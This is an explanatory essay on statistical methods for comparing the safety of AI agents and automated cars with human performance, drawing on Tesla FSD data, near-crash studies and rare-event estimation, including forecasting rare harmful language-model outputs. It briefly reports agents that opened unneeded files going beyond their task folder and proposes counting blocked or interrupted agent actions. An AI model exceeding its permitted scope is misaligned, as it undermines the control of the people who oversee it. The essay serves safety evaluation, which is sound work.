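Electrek reported that Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles for Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* lists Tesla's figures for three groups of human drivers. FSD's advantage over human drivers depends on which group is used for comparison.

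| Human drivers | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Tesla drivers without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Tesla drivers with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

The figure for all US drivers is the weakest. Tesla calculates it by dividing total US traffic mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. For its own cars, a major collision is roughly one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. Many cars need a tow after a crash in which no airbag deployed, so the human count probably includes milder crashes. For minor collisions, Tesla multiplies its estimate of the US rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. The average US car is also more than 12 years old, as Koopman points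 out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. According to New Mobility News' *Reuters* (2026), Reuters asked eleven traffic-safety researchers about the statistics Tesla had shown European regulators, and ten concluded that the statistics were not a safety analysis.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, has better data. It breaks down North American miles and major collisions in 2025 by road type. The manual column below covers only Teslas with active safety features.

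| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

FSD's overall rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. Standardising the manual rates to FSD's mix of roads lowers the overall manual rate from 0.507 to 0.393 and narrows the gap to 49%. So FSD keeps most of its advantage, unlike Autopilot in Goodall's analysis, and it has a lower rate than manual driving on every type of road.

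The 49% still doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Tesla acknowledges that the data don't adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which could influence when drivers switch FSD on. Supervising drivers also prevent some crashes that the system would have had by itself. The figure compares people supervising FSD with people driving with emergency braking and warnings, so both groups are humans with AI help.

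Comparisons over time need the same adjustment for road type. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis of Tesla's data, reports that the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. That shift would have raised FSD's overall crash rate even if FSD drove as well as before on every road.

### Remedies and their limits

Matching compares each of the agent's tasks with a similar human one. In the office with easy and hard tasks, suppose the agent did 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the humans did 200 easy and 800 hard. One-to-one matching gives 200 easy pairs and 100 hard pairs, in which the humans fail on 4.7% of tasks and the agent on 6%. The comparison now correctly shows that the agent fails more often, but it leaves out 700 tasks on each side. The result also describes a mix of easy and hard tasks that neither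 side had.

Standardisation keeps all the tasks, but it requires reliable failure rates for both the agent and people in every category of task. If no person has done a certain kind of task since the agent arrived, there is no current human rate to reweight. The office must also classify tasks before anyone attempts them. If it labels a task "hard" because the agent failed on it, the agent will appear to do well on easy tasks whatever its ability.

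Weighting adjusts individual records instead of category averages. Each record's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the sample. In SHRP 2, a young driver's miles get a weight of 12/37, or 0.32, and the miles of a driver aged 40 to 54 get a weight of 28/12, or 2.33. Large weights make the result depend on a few people.

None of these methods can adjust for a difference that nobody recorded, but a negative control, which is an outcome the agent can't influence, can sometimes reveal one. Suppose the scanner damages some files before they reach the office. If the agent's tasks still contain only half as many damaged files as the clerks' tasks after adjustment, the office is probably giving the agent cleaner work in ways its categories miss. Tesla could similarly count crashes in which another driver hit a car that had been waiting at a red light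 for ten seconds. If those were also half as common per mile with FSD on, lighter traffic would be a better explanation than good driving. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a negative control only detects biases that affect it too. Damaged scans, for example, would not reveal that the clerks get vaguer instructions.

Researchers can also calculate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain a result. Suppose certain conditions, such as heavy traffic in the rain, multiply the crash rate by g. If they make up a share m of manual miles and a share f of FSD miles, they inflate the ratio of the manual rate to the FSD rate by

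(1 + m × (g − 1)) / (1 + f × (g − 1))

This factor would have to be about 1.97 to account for FSD's whole 49% advantage. If the conditions triple the risk and drivers never use FSD in them, m would have to be 49%, meaning that people do about half their manual driving in such conditions. That is hard to believe, though several smaller differences could together produce a factor that large.

Autopilot's remaining 10% is much easier to explain away, because the factor would need to be only 1.11 and m about 6%. Goodall notes that some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow and that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, so a difference of that size is quite plausible.

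### Agents leave fuller records than people

Software can log nearly everything an agent does, but mistakes that people quickly correct leave little or no record. A clerk who drags the wrong file to the bin and straight back leaves at most two lines in a server log, which nobody reads, and one who corrects a wrong figure before saving a document leaves none. So the more closely a company examines an agent's log, the worse the agent will look compared with the company's staff.

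The true rate is the recorded rate divided by the share of events recorded, as with unreported crash injuries. Suppose the records show 6 wrong deletions per 10,000 tasks for the agent and 3 for the staff. If they contain all of the agent's mistakes but only 30% of the staff's, the true staff rate is 3 / 0.3 = 10, which is higher than the agent's 6. The true rates are equal if the records contain half of the staff's mistakes. A company that doesn't know the exact share may well be able to tell whether it is more than half.

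Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. The article also gives an estimate, which it attributes to NHTSA, that average Americans crash once every 500,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.6 crashes over the same distance, so the robotaxis' crash rate looks almost nine times as high. But robotaxi operators have to report crashes that many drivers never report to the police. If the human figure includes only 40% of comparable crashes, human drivers would have had 4, and the robotaxis' rate would still be 3.5 times as high.

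A table can also show a zero because nobody collected the data. Tesla's 2025 data show no minor collisions for its older cars without active safety features, because Tesla doesn't log the events it uses to detect them.

An office can reduce the problem by counting mistakes at the same stage for both sides, for example files still missing at the end of the day. Mistakes that agents or clerks have corrected themselves by then don't count against them. The office can also have reviewers check a random sample of finished tasks without knowing who did them. This fairly compares the mistakes still visible in finished work, but not those corrected along the way. Logging the clerks as closely as the agent would capture more of the corrected mistakes, but it would considerably reduce the clerks' privacy and might change how they work.

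Even a complete log doesn't show which actions were mistakes. A wrong deletion looks like any other until someone misses the file, and a clerk who knows the folders may notice sooner than an agent's user does. So some of the agent's mistakes will stay hidden too. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If an agent considers deleting a folder but decides against it, evaluators shouldn't count that as an event, because nobody records how often a clerk has the same thought.

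## When can near misses stand in for serious harm?

A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm but did not, such as a clerk dragging the wrong file to the bin and straight back. Near misses are far more common than lost files, so evaluators might count them when serious mistakes are too rare to compare. Road researchers, who call them near-crashes or traffic conflicts, have done this since the 1960s, and their results show when such counts mislead.

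### Too few crashes at one junction

In the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a group of 84 junctions without traffic lights averaged about four crashes a year each. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. To measure a junction's crash rate to within about 20%, engineers therefore need data on around 100 crashes, which would take 25 years to collect at that rate. Over three years, junctions with the same underlying rate could have anywhere from 5 to 19 crashes.

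Engineers who use three-year crash counts to pick out the worst junctions will pick some that were merely unlucky. If all 84 junctions have a true average of 12 crashes in three years, chance alone gives about eight of them 17 or more. Suppose a contractor then gives those eight a treatment that does nothing. Their average will still fall to about 12 over the next three years, an effect called regression to the mean, and the contractor can claim to have cut crashes by at least 29%. Near misses happen often enough for observers to collect a useful number in days or weeks, before the traffic changes and without waiting for people to get hurt.

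### From evasive actions to collision courses

Perkins and Harris developed the first practical method for identifying traffic conflicts while at General Motors and presented it in *Traffic conflict characteristics-accident potential at intersections* (1968). They defined more than twenty types of conflict and recognised them by evasive actions such as braking or swerving, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. But careful drivers also brake early when nothing threatens them. In 1977, a workshop in Oslo proposed a narrower definition, under which two road users are in conflict only if they risk colliding unless one changes speed or direction.

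Lund University's Swedish technique, which Christer Hydén helped to develop, also requires a collision course. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Varhelyi, 2018) describes how an observer with a week's training stands at a junction and notes when someone starts to brake or swerve. The observer estimates that person's speed and the time left before a collision would have occurred, and a chart converts the two into a severity level. Hydén pictured traffic as a pyramid with harmless encounters at the base, conflicts above them and crashes at the top. Anyone who knew the pyramid's exact shape could calculate the number of crashes from the number of conflicts.

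In practice the calculation is rough. Laureshyn and Varhelyi report a strong statistical relation between serious conflicts and police-reported accidents, but they call the conversion reasonably accurate in one place and not very accurate in another. *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents*, an early Swedish study of 50 junctions in Malmö, found that the relation depended overwhelmingly on the kind of road user and the usual speed at the junction. This suggests that the pyramid has a different shape for different road users and speeds.

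### Three measures of one encounter

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a van pulls out of a side road and blocks the lane 30 metres ahead. The van is crossing at a right angle, so the closing speed is the car's speed, 15 m/s. The car's driver slows steadily to 5 m/s over the next three seconds, covering 30 metres. The van clears the lane after 2.5 seconds, and nobody is hurt.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed and direction:

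TTC = gap / closing speed = 30 / 15 = 2.0 seconds

Since the van needs 2.5 seconds to get out of the way, the two are on a collision course. The deceleration needed to avoid the impact is

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × gap) = 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s²

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the spot and the other reaching it:

PET = 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 seconds

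*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) notes that time to collision is defined only when road users are on a collision course. It is therefore undefined for two cars travelling five metres apart at the same speed on a motorway, although the rear driver could hardly avoid a crash if the front one braked hard. A time to collision of two seconds also counts the same at walking pace as at motorway speed, whereas the Swedish technique takes speed into account.

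The required deceleration accounts for speed but not for reaction time or grip. If the driver looks up a second late, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the required deceleration doubles to 7.5 m/s². On ice, even 3.75 m/s² may be impossible. The formula also assumes that the van stays still, but the van was moving out of the way, so slowing at 2.4 m/s² would have been just enough.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. However, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that it can't be used to trigger a warning, because it is known only after the encounter is over. PET can also make a dangerous encounter look mild. If the driver had made an emergency stop just short of the van and waited there for four seconds, the PET would have been several seconds longer.

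These differences matter in real data. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) applied up to 51 versions of 33 safety metrics to recordings of ordinary driving on German motorways and near-crashes on a test track. Two metrics agreed if they both classified a moment as safe or both as unsafe, or if they ranked two moments in the same order of risk. Agreement averaged 0.65, where 1 is complete agreement. For metrics that ranked motorway moments, it averaged only 0.52, and two unrelated rankings without ties would score about 0.5. Metrics that classified moments as safe or unsafe agreed much more, at 0.73 on the motorway and 0.92 on the test track. But even on the test track, the car that most often had less than three seconds to a collision did not have the highest collision rate. An evaluator who can choose the metric after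 seeing the data can probably find one that favours whichever side they prefer.

### What a surrogate has to satisfy

Near misses can stand in for serious harm only if the two tend to have the same causes, the ratio between them is stable across the people and conditions being compared, and interventions move both in the same direction. The last condition fails if, for example, a company starts emptying its recycle bin every hour instead of every month. Clerks will restore fewer files, which looks like a drop in near misses, but they will lose more files for good.

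*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used the 100-Car data to test versions of the first two conditions, that near-crashes and crashes have a similar causal mechanism and that their frequencies are strongly associated. It compared the near-crashes and the 69 crashes with complete data against about 17,000 random clips of ordinary driving. For each of five risk factors, it calculated the odds ratio from crashes alone and from crashes and near-crashes together. If the ratio of near-crashes to crashes were the same with and without the factor, adding near-crashes would multiply the number of events with the factor and the number without it by the same amount, so the odds ratio would not change.

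| Risk factor | Odds ratio, crashes only (95% interval) | Odds ratio, near-crashes included |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Wet, icy or otherwise poor surface | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| No full daylight | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

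Including near-crashes made every estimate more precise but also lower. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using near-crashes in small studies and treat the combined odds ratio as a lower bound on the true value.

The figures for drowsiness show where the bias comes from. Drowsy drivers had 14 crashes and 97 near-crashes, or 0.144 crashes per near-crash. The other drivers had 55 and 664, or 0.083. The odds ratio for near-crashes alone is 4.08, and

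odds ratio for crashes = 4.08 × (0.144 / 0.083) ≈ 7.1

Drivers reacted to the danger in 95% of near-crashes but in only 66% of crashes. A driver who has nodded off doesn't brake, so what would have been a near-crash for an alert driver becomes a crash.

The bias can also make a risk look larger, as it would if a factor made close calls more frequent but easier to escape. Near-crashes can even make a harmful factor such as tiredness look protective. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, cites a study of 3,270 recorded safety events involving lorries, in which the relative risk of an event was 1.9 times as high when observers rated the driver as less fatigued.

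### The dispute over Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small mishaps predict large ones goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents and described a triangle with 300 unsafe acts and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. If all three have the same causes, reducing unsafe acts and minor injuries should also reduce major injuries. Guo and colleagues present surrogate measures as closely related to this triangle, but Knipling rejects the triangle for traffic.

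His main evidence comes from Guo's own data. Single-vehicle events, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54% of the crashes but only 7.8% of the near-crashes. Across 54 factors that can set off an event, the profiles of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of just 0.18. The correlation for weather was 0.99, but that is weak evidence that the two are alike. Most of both kinds of event happened in clear weather, presumably because most driving does, so almost any two kinds of traffic event would show a similar correlation.

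The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies just as much. Drivers in the 100-Car study had one crash for every 2 near-crashes in single-vehicle events, one for every 25 in conflicts with the vehicle ahead, and one for every 115 in conflicts with a vehicle in the next lane. Even minor crashes are a poor guide to fatal ones. Knipling reports that head-on crashes in which a passenger vehicle crossed the centre of the road made up 17.7% of fatal lorry crashes in 2012 but 0.2% of those with only property damage.

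Near-crashes still provide some information about individual drivers. In Guo and colleagues' regression, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% increase in a driver's expected number of crashes. Knipling quotes the underlying coefficient, 0.21, as if it were a correlation, which makes the link look weaker than the analysis implies. He accepts using near-crashes to assess individual drivers, and also accepts matching a specific kind of event to a specific kind of crash, such as hard braking to rear-end collisions in traffic.

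*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, also supports a limited use of near misses. Raters graded 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity. The study concludes that near-crashes are useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that their validity for extreme crashes needs more research. Knipling seems right that a single total combining different types of near miss is weak evidence of serious harm, but Guo's approach is defensible within one type of event.

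### When the mix changes

A total that combines different kinds of near misses is especially misleading when a new system's mix of them differs from people's. In *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025) used SHRP 2 driving data to estimate that there are about 16 near-crashes for each severe crash when a vehicle turns across another's path, and 115 in rear-end conflicts. If a system prevented 100 rear-end near-crashes and added 50 in turns, near-crashes would fall by 50, but the expected number of severe crashes would rise by 50/16 − 100/115, or about 2.3.

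Bärgman and colleagues call the number of near misses per serious harm a multiplier, and recommend a separate one for each type of event. With N near misses of a type and a multiplier m, the expected harm is

expected harms = Σ N / m

In a hypothetical office, people and an agent do the same amount of work. There is one serious harm for every 100 near misses of type X, and one for every 10,000 of type Y.

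| | Multiplier | Human near misses | Human harms | Agent near misses | Agent harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Type Y | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 11,000 | 11 | 4,000 | 20.2 |

The agent has 64% fewer near misses but causes 84% more serious harm, so a manager who saw only the near-miss totals would wrongly choose the agent.

Separate multipliers solve the problem only if they are the same for people and the agent. If the agent recovers from type X mistakes more reliably than people do, and its multiplier is 400, it causes 5.2 harms instead of 20.2 and is safer than the staff after all. Bärgman and colleagues similarly assume in an example that a system prevents the same share of near-crashes as of severe crashes, but they warn that this assumption may often be wrong. A system could even reduce near-crashes while causing more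 severe crashes.

To estimate a multiplier, researchers still need to observe some actual harms, which takes time. If an office records 1,000 near misses and 10 harms of the same type, the exact 95% Poisson interval for the harms is 4.8 to 18.4, so the multiplier could be from about 54 to 208 near misses per harm. For type Y, the same precision would take 100,000 near misses. (Extreme value theory, which extrapolates from how close the near misses came, can reduce the need for observed harms.) Near misses therefore save time mainly when many organisations pool their records to estimate a multiplier that each can then use.

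### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their test mileage and disengagements. A disengagement meant the car left autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. The state's motor vehicle department, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, described the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies, even though miles per disengagement look like a safety score.

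Disengagements fail all three conditions as a surrogate for crashes. A test driver may take over out of caution when no crash was coming. The number of disengagements per avoided crash depends on the routes, the vehicles and the company's instructions to its drivers. Telling drivers to wait longer before taking over would reduce disengagements but make a crash more likely.

The reports also gave companies a reason to keep the number low, and the definition allowed it, because someone had to judge whether safety had required each takeover. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles in identical cars, and each has 100 takeovers. If one reports them all and the other reports only the 20 it considers necessary, the first has 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second has 5,000. A company could also do its hardest tests on private roads or in other states, which the reports did not cover.

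*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes that earlier analyses found large differences between companies in reporting practices and test conditions. These incentives would produce such differences, but so would honest differences in judgement, which makes it hard to tell how much companies adjusted their behaviour to the reports. California has since widened its reporting rules beyond disengagements, so figures are harder to compare over time. When a single company keeps its routes and instructions fixed, disengagements may still help its engineers find faults.

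### Candidate near misses for AI agents

An office could count similar events for its agents. The four candidates below are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them against actual harm the way Guo and colleagues tested near-crashes.

| Near miss | Harm it may precede | Evidence for the link | Do people leave the same trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions stop an attempted action | Data leak or unauthorised change | Indirect: agents that opened unneeded files more often went beyond the task folder, but the study did not measure harm | Partly: servers log refused access, but people rarely try what they know is forbidden |
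| Someone undoes a destructive command in time | Permanent loss of data | Strong in logic, since only the rescue separates it from the harm, but the ratio is unknown | Often, if both work on the same server |
| A person interrupts the agent | Any harm the next step would have done | Weak: people also interrupt because they are impatient or have changed their minds | Rarely: nobody logs a manager's word to a clerk |
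| Someone catches a wrong message in draft | Leak of private information or a costly false statement | Strong for the single message, but the ratio is unknown | Rarely: people correct most errors while typing |

In every row, someone or something has stopped the mistake, so the count also depends on how well the safeguards work. With M mistakes, of which a share s is caught in time,

near misses = s × M

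harms = (1 − s) × M

If an agent makes 100 mistakes and the safeguards catch 90, the office records 90 near misses and suffers 10 harms. If they catch only 50, near misses fall by 44% and harms rise fivefold. An agent that never notices its own mistakes may also have few near misses because, like a driver who has nodded off, it doesn't correct them before they cause harm. The office should therefore count caught and uncaught mistakes together where it can, and separately report the share caught.

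Blocked attempts are easy to log but hard to interpret. An agent may learn what it is allowed to do by trying, while a clerk can see that a button is greyed out, so a hundred refusals from an agent may be less alarming than ten from a clerk. Loosening the permissions would also reduce refusals while increasing the risk. Comparing agents with people makes sense only if both have the same permissions and reviewers judge what each blocked action would have done.

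Commands that are later undone look like the best near misses for comparing agents with people. A shared server can record deletions and restorations in the same way for both, just as software projects record reverts regardless of who wrote the code. The office could check whether the ratio of restored files to lost ones is similar across teams, and then whether a new confirmation prompt reduces the number of each. But this measure covers only actions that someone can undo, so it would miss a harmful email that has already reached a customer.

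Interruptions have the same weakness as disengagements. Their frequency depends on the supervisor as well as the agent, since a nervous supervisor often stops a good agent and an inattentive one lets a bad agent carry on. Managers who get a bonus for low interruption rates also have a reason to ignore problems. Reviewers could remove most false alarms by replaying the interrupted tasks in a copy of the system and counting only those in which the agent would have done damage, but this is expensive.

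Drafts are the hardest to compare, because the clerks' corrections usually leave no record. The office could put all outgoing mail, from clerks and agents alike, through the same automatic check, which would hold a message if, for example, it had a confidential attachment and was going to an outside address. The office would count the held messages that the sender corrected. For both clerks and agents, this count would leave out mistakes corrected before the sender pressed "send". Reviewers could read a random sample of sent mail to look for errors the check had missed.

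## How can the rate of a very rare event be estimated?

The most serious harms may not happen during a trial. In that case, there is no count to compare and no way to check how many near misses occur for each harm. If a company gives an agent 30,000 filing tasks and finds no wrong deletions, the agent's rate of wrong deletions could still be above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

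### What zero events prove

If wrong deletions happen independently at a rate λ per task, their number in n tasks follows a Poisson distribution with mean λn. The probability of seeing none is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a company that sees no wrong deletions in 30,000 tasks can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 / 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If there is one wrong deletion, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the company would need about 47,000 tasks to support the same limit.

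A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance (e^(−1.5)) of completing 30,000 tasks without a wrong deletion. Even at 1 in 100,000, it would fail about one time in four.

### What a comparison costs

Showing that an agent is better than people takes far more tasks. Suppose the staff's rate λ₀ is 1 in 10,000 and the agent's true rate λ₁ is half that. The company accepts a 5% risk of declaring the agent better when it isn't, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

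The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, almost regardless of the mean. The two expected square roots must therefore differ by

√(nλ₀) − √(nλ₁) = (1.645 + 0.842) / 2

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the standard normal distribution for a 5% risk and 80% power. Solving for n gives

n = 2.487² / (4 × (√λ₀ − √λ₁)²) = 6.185 / (4 × (0.01 − 0.00707)²) ≈ 180,000 tasks

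In that many tasks, the staff would make about 18 wrong deletions and the agent 9. An exact Poisson calculation gives a slightly higher figure of 194,000 tasks.

This treats the staff's rate as known exactly, but it usually comes from a log that is itself a sample. If the log covers n_H staff tasks and the agent does n_A tasks, the condition becomes

1/n_A + 1/n_H = 1/180,000

If the staff and agent samples are the same size, each needs 360,000 tasks to reach 80% power. If the company has a million staff tasks on record, the agent needs about 220,000. If the log covers fewer than 180,000 staff tasks, the company can't reach 80% power however long it tests the agent. The filing office, whose staff make 7.5 wrong deletions per 10,000 tasks and whose agent makes 6, would need about 370,000 tasks from each by the same method, but its records cover only 12,000 staff tasks and 10,000 agent tasks.

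Clustered events provide less information than the same number of separate events. If every misunderstanding leads to five wrong deletions, the company needs five times as many tasks (900,000 instead of 180,000) to detect the same difference in rates.

Clustering by user matters even when no task fails. Suppose the 30,000 clean tasks came from 300 users with 100 tasks each, and a certain fault affects only people who name their folders in an unusual way. For that fault, the trial provides only 300 independent observations, so up to 1% of users (3/300) could have the problem.

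Model versions can form clusters too. If ten versions each do 3,000 tasks without a wrong deletion, the limit for their average rate is 1 in 10,000, but the limit for any one of them is 1 in 1,000. Even if 26% of all versions had a serious fault, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the ten had it (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so these results give a company little assurance about an eleventh version.

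### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind dates from 2016, when Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than people's. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

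n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. To show with 80% power that their death rate was 20% lower than the human rate, they would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. They added that even these figures were optimistic because the human rate is uncertain and changes over time, having been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

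*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, because that formula is exact. It hardly affects the 11 billion either, since the cars would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But it matters for large improvements. For cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, while an exact Poisson calculation gives 578 million. In the filing example, their formula gives 124,000 tasks instead of 194,000, and a trial with 124,000 tasks would have a power of only 57%.

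Waymo's 271.3 million miles are more than enough to show a reduction in injuries in the places where its cars drive. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and by the exact method, showing an 80% reduction takes only about 8 million.

The same mileage has not shown whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. The 275-million-mile figure applies only to cars that have been involved in no deaths, and Waymo may have had up to three fatal crashes. Three would not be clearly fewer than human drivers would have had over that distance.

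### Extending the tail of near misses

Extreme value theory can estimate a crash rate from near misses, even when no crashes have been recorded. For many different distributions, the values beyond a high threshold roughly follow the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Researchers fit a curve from this family to the near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, used time to collision as the measure. Researchers first record the shortest time to collision in each encounter. They then choose a threshold u, for example 1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters that fall below it. If Y is how far below the threshold an encounter falls, the fitted curve is

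P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly closer calls become rarer. The shape ξ determines whether the tail goes on indefinitely or stops at some point. (If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).) At a collision, the time to collision is zero, so y equals u. If a share π of encounters falls below the threshold, then

crashes per year = encounters per year × π × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

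Suppose a junction has 52,000 encounters a year, 2% of them below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds. The result depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that end in a collision | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 7 |
| −0.1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.06, so the data could not reliably distinguish between these three cases.

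An alternative is to divide the recording into blocks of equal length and keep the closest call in each. The largest values in such blocks follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of the curve, and x is the near-miss measure with its sign reversed so that larger values are more dangerous. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, applied the theory to right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. They filmed each junction for eight hours and measured post-encroachment times. At seven of the twelve, the estimated number of crashes fell within the confidence interval based on past crashes.

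A perfect method would have achieved about eleven, but estimates from eight hours of video are very uncertain. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as those from four years of crash counts.

The project report *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* describes another difficulty, caused by slow queues. When a queue blocks a junction, cars pass close behind one another at low speed, which produces many short post-encroachment times but little danger. Including these times can exaggerate the risk, while leaving them all out would make a congested junction look safe.

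Liu and colleagues used near misses in simulated traffic to predict crashes at five junctions in Leeds, then compared the predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. The predictions were in line with the crash record when the simulation used a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, but were not meaningful when it used a standard rule-based model. The number of crashes in the trained model's simulations predicted real crashes poorly, which suggests that the model had learned how people nearly crash but not how they crash.

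The result is encouraging, but three years of crashes at one junction are an easy test to pass. If a junction had six crashes in that time, any prediction between 0.7 and 4.4 crashes a year would fall within the 95% interval.

The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) filmed a crossing in Athens for four hours and recorded 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, of which 54 fell below their threshold of about one second. They estimated the risk at 0.069, 0.021 or 0.006, depending on the tail model. If these were crash probabilities per encounter, even the lowest would mean 17 crashes in four hours, at a crossing that averages 0.57 a year. They then converted the risks into yearly crash counts, and one model gave 0.572. But the conversion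 appears to use the crossing's own crash record, so the match doesn't validate the method.

Extrapolation assumes that the process behaves smoothly beyond the levels anyone has observed (*Road safety of passing maneuvers*, 2018). That assumption fails if crashes and near misses happen in different ways. For example, a curve fitted mostly to alert drivers who brake late may greatly underestimate crashes by drowsy drivers who never brake. The estimate also fails if near misses cluster but the analysis treats them as independent, or if traffic changes after the recording.

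### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

An office agent has no obvious equivalent of time to collision, since a file is either deleted or not. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability p that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the model.

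Jones and colleagues converted each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plotted the highest scores against how rare they were. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the upper tail is roughly a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solved for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

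Suppose that 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should therefore have a p of at least about 0.2%, and one in a million at least about 6.5%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

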